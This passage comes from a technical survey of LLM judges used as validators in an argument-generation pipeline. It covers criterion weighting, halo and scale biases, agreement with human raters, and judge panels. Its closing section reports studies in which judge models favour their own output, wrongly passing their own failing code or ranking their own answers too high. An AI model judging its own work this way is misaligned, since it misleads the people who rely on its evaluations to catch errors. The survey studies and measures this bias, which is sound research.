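| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
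| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.762 |

Asking the model for weights directly improved on equal weights by less than one percentage point at best, and did slightly worse on two benchmarks. Weights from pairwise comparisons, each made in a separate call, gained between 1.3 and 4.2 points. When the model made all the comparisons in a single response, the score on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, below that of equal weights.

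These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, and their main results have no confidence intervals. When each of four other models checked the criteria, the gain on RubricBench was only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and with one of those models the method did slightly worse than equal weights on ResearchQA. The method also needs K(K − 1) calls per round for K criteria, which is 6 for Chauhan's three criteria and 90 for ten.

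Qian and colleagues also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed while changing how the scores were combined, but their results were less encouraging. Their simplest scheme picked the better response in 73.2% of pairs with one judge and 73.0% with another. Two of the alternatives combined scores in stages, following a hierarchy of criteria, and two gave less weight to criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Compared with the simplest scheme, the best result was a gain of 0.27 points and the worst was a loss of 1.67.

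In the simplest scheme that Qian and colleagues tested, a model rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and the program turns these ratings into weights. They did not test equal weights, so their experiment measures what more elaborate schemes add to a weighted rubric. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, mainly measure the benefit of using unequal weights instead of equal ones.

The results are closer where the two experiments overlap. In Yang and colleagues' tests, methods that asked for rough levels of importance did better than those that asked for exact numbers. One gained 1.1 points over equal weights on RubricBench, nearly half of the 2.4 points that pairwise comparisons gained. Yang and colleagues also tested the method for reducing the weight of related criteria, which came within 0.2 points of directly requested weights on RubricBench. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding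 that the method adds little to a rubric with importance ratings. Qian and colleagues did not test weights from pairwise comparisons, so their results do not contradict the additional gain that Yang and colleagues report from those weights. Together, the results suggest that rough weights are usually better than equal ones and that refining them further brings a small, less certain improvement.

Average accuracy may understate how much the weights matter in a pipeline like Chauhan's. A response that is better on every criterion ranks first under any positive weights, so the weights matter only when candidates have different strengths. Chauhan's generator is designed to produce such candidates by writing an orthodox and an unorthodox argument. One large weight can also decide the result more easily among three criteria than among twenty. The benchmarks have a preferred response for testing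 the weights, whereas how much a Hamilton simulation should value fidelity over intellectual strength is partly a decision about what the system is for.

### Writing and refining the criteria

Chauhan applies the same three criteria to every question. Many recent systems have a model write a new rubric for each question, which allows more specific criteria but can make judgments worse. Qian and colleagues compared a judge that used no rubric with one that used a rubric written in a single attempt from the question alone. The rubric helped on three of six benchmarks and hurt on the other three, including JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.6%.

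A rubric can miss criteria that experts would include. Qian and colleagues had a model either list criteria directly or start with broad headings and divide them into smaller parts. They measured what share of the experts' criteria each rubric covered. According to one judge, coverage rose from 52.2% with a direct list to 57.4% with headings. But direct listing averaged 56.8% when it was repeated to match the number of model calls the headings method used, so most of the gain may not come from the headings. The second judge found a smaller gain over a single direct list but a somewhat clearer advantage over the repeated lists.

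A sensible criterion can still fail to separate good answers from bad ones, or produce different scores from different judges. Telling the model to avoid these faults barely helped. Qian and colleagues had more success when they tested revised criteria on two strong, two middling and two weak sample responses. They kept the criteria that separated the responses and got similar scores from two judges. However, a criterion can separate the samples for an irrelevant reason. When they selected revisions by these results alone, 17.8% of those they kept were invalid for the task. Checking the meaning of each revision first removed the invalid ones.

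The combined procedure raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9% on a set of difficult pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, so this is weak evidence that the rubrics are useful. Better evidence comes from the complete system, which adds the headings and a final check for gaps and repetition. It had the highest accuracy on five of the six benchmarks and scored 68.2% on the hard chat questions, compared with 58.1% for the judge without a rubric.

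A similar trial could test Chauhan's rubric. A historian could supply strong, middling and weak imitations of Hamilton for the validator to score. If they all got nearly the same score for "personality consistency", that criterion would need a more precise description. The trial would also show whether the validator catches factual errors when it scores "intellectual strength" or whether accuracy needs its own criterion.

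### Why the effective weights can differ from the stated ones

A criterion affects the ranking only if the candidates get different scores on it. If all three arguments score 8 for principles, the 60% weight changes nothing, and the other two criteria decide the winner. This could happen often in Chauhan's pipeline, because all three candidates come from a brief built around one principle. A criterion's influence depends roughly on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so the stated weights can be misleading even when the calculation is exact.

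The halo effect also changes the spread. A judge that likes an argument overall may raise its scores on every criterion, including those on which it is weak. Suppose this pulls each score in the worked example halfway towards that candidate's own average. The unorthodox argument's scores of 6, 8 and 10 become 7, 8 and 9. The totals are then 7.69 for the orthodox argument, 7.55 for the unorthodox one and 7.76 for the pragmatic one, which now wins. The stated weights are still 60%, 25% and 15%, but the totals are the same as if weights of about 47%, 29% and 24% had been applied to the original scores. If the halo were complete, each candidate would receive its own average on every criterion, and the weights would make no difference.

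Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this effect by having twelve LLM judges mark 977 Portuguese essays on five skills, under a plan registered before data collection. Good writers tend to do well on all five skills, so their scores are correlated anyway. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill, then measured how strongly the remaining variation was correlated across skills. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

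Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether this is worse than the halo effect in people. The planned comparison suggested that it might be, but the human scores came from English essays marked on different skills. When Sunkavalli had the models mark two sets of essays that trained people had also marked, the people showed the stronger effect. The median judge had a correlation of 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. This check was not part of the original plan, and the measure is sensitive to how the statistical model is set up.

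There is better evidence for a remedy, which is to score each skill in a separate call. When six of the cheaper judges did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. This test was also exploratory. Separate calls did not alter the main conclusions in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison with classifiers, but the two results are compatible, since a judge can separate the criteria better without becoming much more accurate on each one. Even if accuracy barely improves, the separation is valuable for a validator with unequal weights, because the weights can have their intended effect only if the scores measure different things.

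A judge may also reach an overall verdict that has little to do with its scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures this by predicting the verdict from the separate scores, using a formula that allows for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The scores explain a share of the variation in verdicts, R², and the paper treats the rest as a bias of size √(1 − R²). If the scores explained 75% of the variation, the bias would be 0.5. On a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions, this bias tended to be much larger than the one caused by reformatting the answers. Feuer and colleagues attribute it mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design. The four judges, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, and newer ones may follow their rubrics more closely.

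Adding up the scores in code prevents this mismatch in the validator's total, though the model may still choose a winner first and then assign scores to match. Chauhan's final judge is more exposed to this problem because its two criteria, persuasiveness and resilience to criticism, have no stated weights, so its choice can't be checked against a formula.

Even the numbers on the scale can affect a score. Most rubrics use 5 for excellent and 1 for poor, but a judge that follows the descriptions should do equally well with the numbers reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by making 1 the best score and converting the results back, so that a 2 on the reversed scale counts as a 4. They also ran the normal scale twice, because judges do not always repeat their own scores. They measured bias as the agreement between the two normal runs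 minus the agreement between a normal and a reversed run.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than rerunning the judge on the same scale did in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than two percentage points in 30. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when the scale stayed the same but in only 80.8% when it was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent from run to run, at 86.2%, but reversing the scale lowered its agreement only to 81.9%.

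The effect also varied by criterion. For most judges, it was larger for a summary's coherence and relevance than for its consistency with the source article. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against something external, although safety showed a large effect despite having fairly explicit criteria. If they are right, a validator could score consistency with principles more reliably by comparing each argument with a written list of Hamilton's principles, while scores for intellectual strength would remain more sensitive to the scale. A bias that affects one criterion more than another can change the spread of that criterion's scores and therefore its effective weight.

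Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text in both directions and averaging the results. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this brought the scores closer to the ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. On the three benchmarks that compare pairs of responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two. Averaging any two sets of scores reduces noise and breaks some ties, so the change of direction may not account for all of the improvement. Scoring in both directions also doubles the number of scoring calls, which adds few calls for three candidates but more if the validator already scores every criterion separately.

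## Whether rubric scores agree with human judgments

A validator can add up its scores correctly and keep its criteria separate, and still give high scores to arguments that people find weak. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and it came from judging general chat answers, which is a different task from judging arguments on several criteria.

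### How far people agree about arguments

Argumentation research commonly distinguishes three dimensions of quality. Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well an argument persuades its audience, which depends on factors such as credibility, emotional appeal and clarity. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement, including by answering counterarguments.

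Suppose an argument for arms sales rests on one ally that used American weapons well. The argument is logically weak because one case is not enough to support its conclusion, but a vivid account of the ally's gratitude could still make it persuasive. If the argument leaves out the risk that the weapons will reach hostile groups, it is also dialectically weak.

Chauhan's final judge assesses persuasiveness, which is a rhetorical quality, and resilience to criticism, which is mostly dialectical. The validator's "intellectual strength" criterion probably mixes logical and dialectical quality. The validator's most heavily weighted criterion, consistency with the founder's principles, fits none of these categories, so research on argument quality does not test it directly.

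People agree only moderately on these qualities. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2025) uses a well-known collection of 320 arguments that experts rated as low, medium or high on 15 aspects of quality. The table shows how well crowdworkers and GPT-4o matched the experts on some of these aspects, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, but it also works with more than two raters and can count small disagreements less than large ones.

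| Aspect | Crowdworkers and experts | GPT-4o and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical quality | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Premises sufficient for the conclusion | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Rhetorical quality | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Dialectical quality | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Counterarguments answered | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Crowdworkers and experts disagreed more than chance would predict about whether an argument answers its counterarguments. Chauhan's red team and final judge are supposed to improve something close to this, so it matters whose judgment the pipeline is meant to match. Agreement was higher on some narrower aspects, such as whether the tone suits the topic (0.54).

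Disagreement between people limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose each person takes the consensus view in 80% of comparisons and departs from it independently in the rest. Two people then agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. A judge that always gave the consensus view would agree with each person in 80% of comparisons, which is more often than two people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time may therefore be nearly as good as another person or much worse, depending on how often people agree with one another.

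### Language models as judges of arguments

GPT-4o agreed with the experts more closely than the crowdworkers did on 11 of the 15 aspects, including overall quality. This is encouraging for a 2024 model, but the method involved more than a single call to a validator. The order in which the prompt listed the aspects substantially affected the ratings, so Dhole and colleagues ran the judge with three orders and averaged the results. With GPT-3.5, averaging raised agreement on overall quality from 0.16 to 0.35. The collection has been public since 2017, so GPT-4o may have seen some of it in training.

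The results were weaker on longer arguments, which Dhole and colleagues took from ProCon.org, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. When GPT-4o rated only the quality of these arguments, its agreement with human annotators was 0.18. Agreement rose to 0.43 when it also rated the relevance of each source document and how well the argument was grounded in the sources. Taking the majority rating across several runs raised the best result to 0.46. Chauhan's validator does not receive the Researcher's dossier of quotations, and giving it the dossier might improve its agreement similarly.

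Dhole and colleagues also replaced sentences in the arguments with statements that contradicted the sources. Scores fell when they replaced 5 sentences in arguments averaging 32 sentences, and fell further when they replaced 20. The judges could not reliably detect smaller differences, and the researchers conclude that the judges do not reliably assess overall quality or how well an argument is grounded in evidence. A validator needs to detect small differences because candidates written by one model from one brief may be similar in quality.

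A larger test had less favourable results. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 1,271 short arguments about 20 debate topics. For each of 13,952 pairs of these arguments, a crowdworker had judged which was better logically, rhetorically and dialectically, or had called a tie. The models answered the same questions.

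Ocampo and colleagues then turned the pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument a strength γ, chosen so that the probability of argument i beating argument j fits the verdicts:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should win 75% of its comparisons against one with strength 1. Fitting the model once to the human verdicts and once to a judge's verdicts gives two sets of strengths to compare.

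The best judge was Llama 3.3 70B with three worked examples in its prompt. It chose the same label as the crowdworker in 52.9% of comparisons, whereas always answering "A" would have matched in about 47%. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for this judge, but that figure is not comparable with kappas from other papers. The paper reports a kappa of 0.29 for random answers and 0.41 to 0.44 for always answering "A", and ordinary kappa would be about zero for both. If the model used the three labels about as often as the crowdworkers did, its ordinary kappa would be about 0.22.

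The rankings agreed somewhat better. The correlation was 0.473 between the two sets of strengths and 0.477 between the two rank orders. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.327. This means that about 66% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, so some of the errors in individual verdicts cancelled out.

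These results are hard to assess because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so there is no way to tell how often another person would have given the same label. The models were also much weaker than today's best, and most of the arguments were only a few sentences long, so the figures are a poor guide to how a leading model would judge Chauhan's policy statements.

Llama's agreement with the crowdworkers was almost the same for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, at between 52.8% and 53.0%. The three may be equally hard to judge, but a halo effect in the model, the crowdworkers or both could produce the same pattern. Replacing the bare instruction with definitions of each dimension's parts, such as the relevance and sufficiency of the premises, hardly changed Llama's agreement (52.4% against 52.3%), so a more detailed rubric does not necessarily improve a judge's agreement with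 people.

Label agreement can also overstate how well a model judges arguments. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B chose the second argument too often, but crowdworkers also chose it in about 40% of comparisons, so the models still matched the human labels 39% to 45% of the time. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the human rankings.

### Research plans and legal answers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues tested stronger judges on longer texts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts compared two plans by different models. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same raw agreement, 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.27. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. These agreement rates are uncertain by about 9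 to 11 percentage points either way, but the choice of judge clearly mattered.

The same judges did much worse when they had to decide whether a plan met each criterion in a rubric. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on only 39% to 40% of these decisions, with a kappa of about 0.10. The three judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions that a plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their decisions that it passed.

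GPT-5-Thinking graded the plans much more strictly than the human experts did. For the better of the two models' plans, Goel and colleagues' figures imply that a majority of experts passed about 84% of criteria, while GPT-5-Thinking passed about 25%. For the other model's plans, the shares were about 78% and 18%. Part of the gap comes from different standards. The automated grading counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail and overlooking no flaws. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

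A strict judge can still be useful for choosing between texts. The better model's plans passed more often with both judges, by about 7 percentage points with GPT-5-Thinking and about 6 with the experts. But strictness matters for a pass mark, so if Chauhan added a minimum validator score, he would need to set it using arguments that people had already marked as acceptable or unacceptable.

Agreement on individual criteria was much better for legal questions. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law, with 12,337 yes-or-no criteria written by legal experts. In one question, a repairer, a lender with a registered mortgage and a later creditor all have claims on the same car, and one criterion is whether the answer says that the mortgage takes priority over the later creditor's pledge. Three experts and the judge model, Qwen3.6-27B,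 checked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

The judge and the experts also ranked the six models similarly, agreeing on the order of 90% of pairs on average. But model rankings benefit from averaging over many questions, whereas a validator has to choose among candidates for a single question.

The wording of the criteria probably explains some of the difference between the legal and research results. Chen and colleagues required each criterion to be a single requirement that an answer either meets or does not. A typical criterion for a research plan is that the proposed system should scale to many tools without using much more computing power. A plan can meet this criterion partly, or include the claim with no explanation of how the system would scale, so two careful readers may disagree. The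 studies also used different judges, fields and instructions, which probably contributed to the difference too.

Comparing criteria within one study removes some of these differences, but raw agreement can still mislead. Goel and colleagues note that judges matched experts more often on whether a plan addresses the stated requirements than on whether it is clear how to carry it out. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with experts 83.6% of the time on requirements and 65.8% on clarity, but its kappas were nearly identical (0.326 and 0.325). The experts usually preferred the same model's plans on requirements, which made agreement by chance more likely. On this evidence, GPT-5-Thinking was no better at judging requirements, the more objective criterion.

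### Why judges can agree with one another but not with people

When people's judgments are expensive, it is tempting to run several LLM judges and trust the result if they agree. The trouble is that they may agree because they have the same bias. Suppose people care only about the quality of the reasoning, Q, while judges also respond to polished style, S, which is unrelated to Q. Let each judge's score be

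score = 0.5Q + 0.5S + 0.71E

where E is that judge's own random error, and Q, S and E each have a variance of 1. Any two judges then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with Q. Averaging more judges removes E but leaves S, so the panel's correlation with Q can never exceed 0.71. Now suppose the judges ignore style and their scores are 0.71Q + 0.71E. They still have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, but a large enough panel would measure Q almost perfectly. Agreement between judges is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which kind of panel one has.

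*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of agreement directly. Five LLM judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages on three criteria. Task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify. The paper classes the other two criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

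| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A builder who saw only the agreement among judges might conclude that they were as reliable as a human panel. The subjective criteria included hallucinations, on which people agreed little more than on linguistic acceptability. A criterion that sounds factual, such as whether an answer invents facts, may therefore still be hard to apply consistently.

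The judges could still have been far from perfect on task quality, despite the 88%. If people's individual errors are independent, a judge that captured exactly what two people's scores have in common would correlate with each person's scores at the square root of the correlation between the two people. This maximum is √0.474, or about 0.69, for task quality and about 0.60 for the subjective criteria. The judges reached 61% of it on task quality, 35% on linguistic acceptability and 40% on hallucinations.

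Averaging human scores can make LLM judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the judges' correlation with individual people on task quality was 0.418, below the 0.474 correlation between people. When they compared each judge with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.519. The average is easier to match because it contains less individual error. A fair test leaves one person out, then compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

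With this fairer test, Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether a panel of judges could match one person. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are correlations. On task quality, the average correlation rose from about 0.49 for one judge to 0.63 for five, above the 0.55 for one person. On linguistic acceptability it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a person, and on hallucinations from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44. Panels helped considerably, but the gains shrank as the panels grew. Extending the trend suggests that an unlimited number of these judges would stay just below one person on the two subjective criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. This fits the example above, in which averaging removes the judges' separate errors but not their shared bias.

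A panel can also do worse than its best member. In Goel and colleagues' comparison of research plans, the majority vote of the three judges matched the experts 69.2% of the time. GPT-5-Thinking alone matched them 75.3% of the time, although the margins of error overlap.

In Ocampo and colleagues' experiment, the models also agreed with each other more than with people about the strength of arguments. The strengths from Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.83 with those from Llama, but each model's correlation with the human strengths was below 0.48. Errors by individual crowdworkers must account for some of this gap, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a shared bias than the Indian-language study, which had three people rate every answer.

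Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even less informative. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) had three models each rate 2,184 arguments from technology companies' earnings calls three times. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature to 0.3 raised the agreement between its runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), from 0.56 to 0.83 for how specific an argument was and from 0.71 to 0.90 for its strength. GPT-4o's accuracy against human ratings did not noticeably change. They report that the models' agreement was higher than that of human annotators, but this compares repeated runs of one model with the separate opinions of different people.

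Researchers have also tried to improve rubrics by making judges agree more. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) divided rubrics into small clauses, found the ones on which five judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite them more clearly. The judges included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation but did not register the plan with an outside body.

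In Han and Kim's study, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges on news summaries from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95% CI −0.037 to 0.021), though a small improvement or decline remains possible. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the change in agreement among judges did not meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

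This result makes sense because the model rewrites an unclear clause without information about which meaning people intended. Suppose one judge applies "consistent with Hamilton's principles" to arguments that reach the conclusion Hamilton would have reached, and another applies it to arguments that start from his premises. A rewrite can make both judges use the first meaning even if historians would choose the second. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

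### What to measure before trusting a validator

A builder could start by having three people score a sample of real candidate arguments on each criterion, without seeing the validator's scores. For the Founding Fathers system, the scorers should know the founders' writings well, since most of the score depends on fidelity. The builder should first check how closely the scorers agree. If they disagree about "personality consistency", the criterion needs a clearer description or a smaller weight, because the validator has no stable standard to match.

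The next step is to compare the validator with each person on each criterion, leaving one person out at a time as described above, because a good correlation on the weighted total could hide poor agreement on one criterion. It also helps to compare the validator with a trivial rule, such as always picking the orthodox candidate. If the experts prefer that candidate for 70% of questions, a validator that agrees with them 70% of the time is no better than the rule.

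The builder should also report how often the people and the validator pass each text, alongside raw agreement and kappa. This would reveal a difference in strictness like the one in the research-plan study. A lower pass mark may be enough if the validator generally scores lower but ranks candidates as people do, but changing the pass mark will not help if the rankings differ.

For that second problem, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend showing the judge human-rated examples rather than adding more judges. In their tests on health questions, one model that received both further training and such examples reached a correlation of 0.18 with human scores, compared with an average of 0.08 for three models that received neither. A correlation of 0.18 is still very low, so the builder would need to test the revised validator on texts that were not the source of the examples.

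Planted errors can reveal scoring faults that a sample of ordinary candidates might miss. The builder could add an invented treaty clause to a good argument, or reverse its conclusion, and check whether the score for the affected criterion falls. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, one criterion passed a response only if it did not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. Criteria that contain a "not" are therefore worth checking separately, and a score can contradict the sensible explanation given with it.

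The human-labelled sample has to be large enough to support a decision. If a validator agrees with people in 75 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate is about 66% to 84%. With 400 comparisons and the same agreement rate, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%. The builder can reuse the labelled sample whenever the judge model, the prompt or the wording of a criterion changes, as long as the sample still resembles the candidates that the generator produces.

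## Biases of models that judge their own output

The same human-labelled sample can show whether a judge scores its own writing too highly. This is an obvious risk in Chauhan's system, which uses one model both to write and to judge.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or output from its model family, higher than the quality warrants. A judge's own output may deserve a high rating, so preferring it isn't always bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges usually put it at or near the top too. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but the other judges placed those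 answers even lower. How often a judge picks its own text is a poor measure of either merit or bias because it depends on both.

### A ratio for undeserved preference

One way to exclude merit is to look only at texts that fail a criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, take the share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes and divide it by the average share for unrelated models:

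ratio = (share of own failures passed) / (average share of unrelated models' failures passed)

Suppose the criterion is that a text contains no commas. Forty of the judge's own texts break this rule, and it wrongly passes 12 of them, or 30%. It wrongly passes 10% of one unrelated model's failures and 20% of another's, an average of 15%. The ratio of its own rate to that average is 30 / 15 = 2. A judge that passes 60% of every model's failures, including its own, is far too lenient, but its ratio is 1, which means no self-preference.

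Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio for 12 judges on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judge must decide whether a piece of code would pass each test. HealthBench has medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. It has no objective answers, so the reference is the majority vote of five LLM judges. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges.

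| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On code, 8 of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had ratios above 1, but only 2 of these were statistically significant. The medical results were mixed, with ratios clearly above 1 for 6 judges and clearly below 1 for 4.

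Self-preference can shift final scores enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, after subtracting each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 about 4.6. These figures may be too low, because the reference panel included a model from every judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues left OpenAI's model out of the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

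GPT-5's ratio on code was about 20 because it wrongly passed 38% of its own failures (128 of 337) but an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38% of its own failures, but it passed 22% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was only 1.71. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own failures accounted for about half a percent of all its verdicts, so errors on them hardly affected its accuracy. A builder who chose a validator by overall accuracy could therefore pick a judge that misses more than a third of the failures in its own candidates.

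Part of GPT-5's ratio may be due to a strong model's errors being harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. These estimates are imprecise, and two programs can fail the same test because of errors that are not equally easy to spot.

### How much of the bias is uncertainty

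A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it fails to identify the right one. A model that got a question wrong will probably also have trouble comparing answers to it, so some of its mistaken votes will go to its own answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted these chance votes as self-preference.

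Their test starts with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. The judge compares the two and gives a probability that its own answer is better. It then does the same for another model's answer that was also worse. Self-preference is the first probability minus the second. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 42.7%, so its self-preference was 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, but its self-preference was only 0.3 points.

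Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The 89.6% matches a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding four combinations on news summaries. In some combinations, the control accounted for more than 100% because the judge was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models'. Counting these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which is still most of the measured self-preference.

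Some self-preference remained after the control. It was significant in all six tests on translation and truthfulness, in 7 of 11 on MMLU, and for five of eight judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, it rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The evidence from MMLU is firmer than the evidence from translation and truthfulness, where other language models decided which answer was better. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and all the tests used pairwise comparison.

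These results are compatible with most of Pombal and colleagues' ratios, which already compare a judge's own failures with other models' failures. If a judge's ratio is r, a fraction 1 − 1/r of its wrong passes on its own work is in excess of its usual rate. The median ratio on IFEval was 1.07, which gives about 7%, close to the 10.4% that Roytburg and colleagues could not explain by uncertainty. GPT-5 on code is an exception, since even its lowest ratio on shared failures, 5.45, gives 82%. Self-preference seems small for many judges and tasks but very large for a few, so an average from other models is a poor guide to a particular validator's bias.

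Ansari and colleagues' experiment suggests that the bias is still common in recent models. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the judges were equally biased, about an eighth of the gap would come from the other judges ranking their own answers too high and so lowering the answer being compared. Random errors alone would not favour strong and weak models alike, so uncertainty is a less likely explanation here. However, doctors have not finished checking the answers, and a judge could sometimes be right to rank its own answer higher than the others do.

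GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (on a 0–5 scale) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may score all answers strictly, so a judge that gives its own work low scores is not necessarily impartial.

### Possible causes

The judge may recognise its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text. On code, the combined ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on the medical benchmark (1.01 against 0.78) and unclear on IFEval. Recognition may not cause the difference, since text typical of a model could be both easier for it to recognise and closer to what it scores highly.

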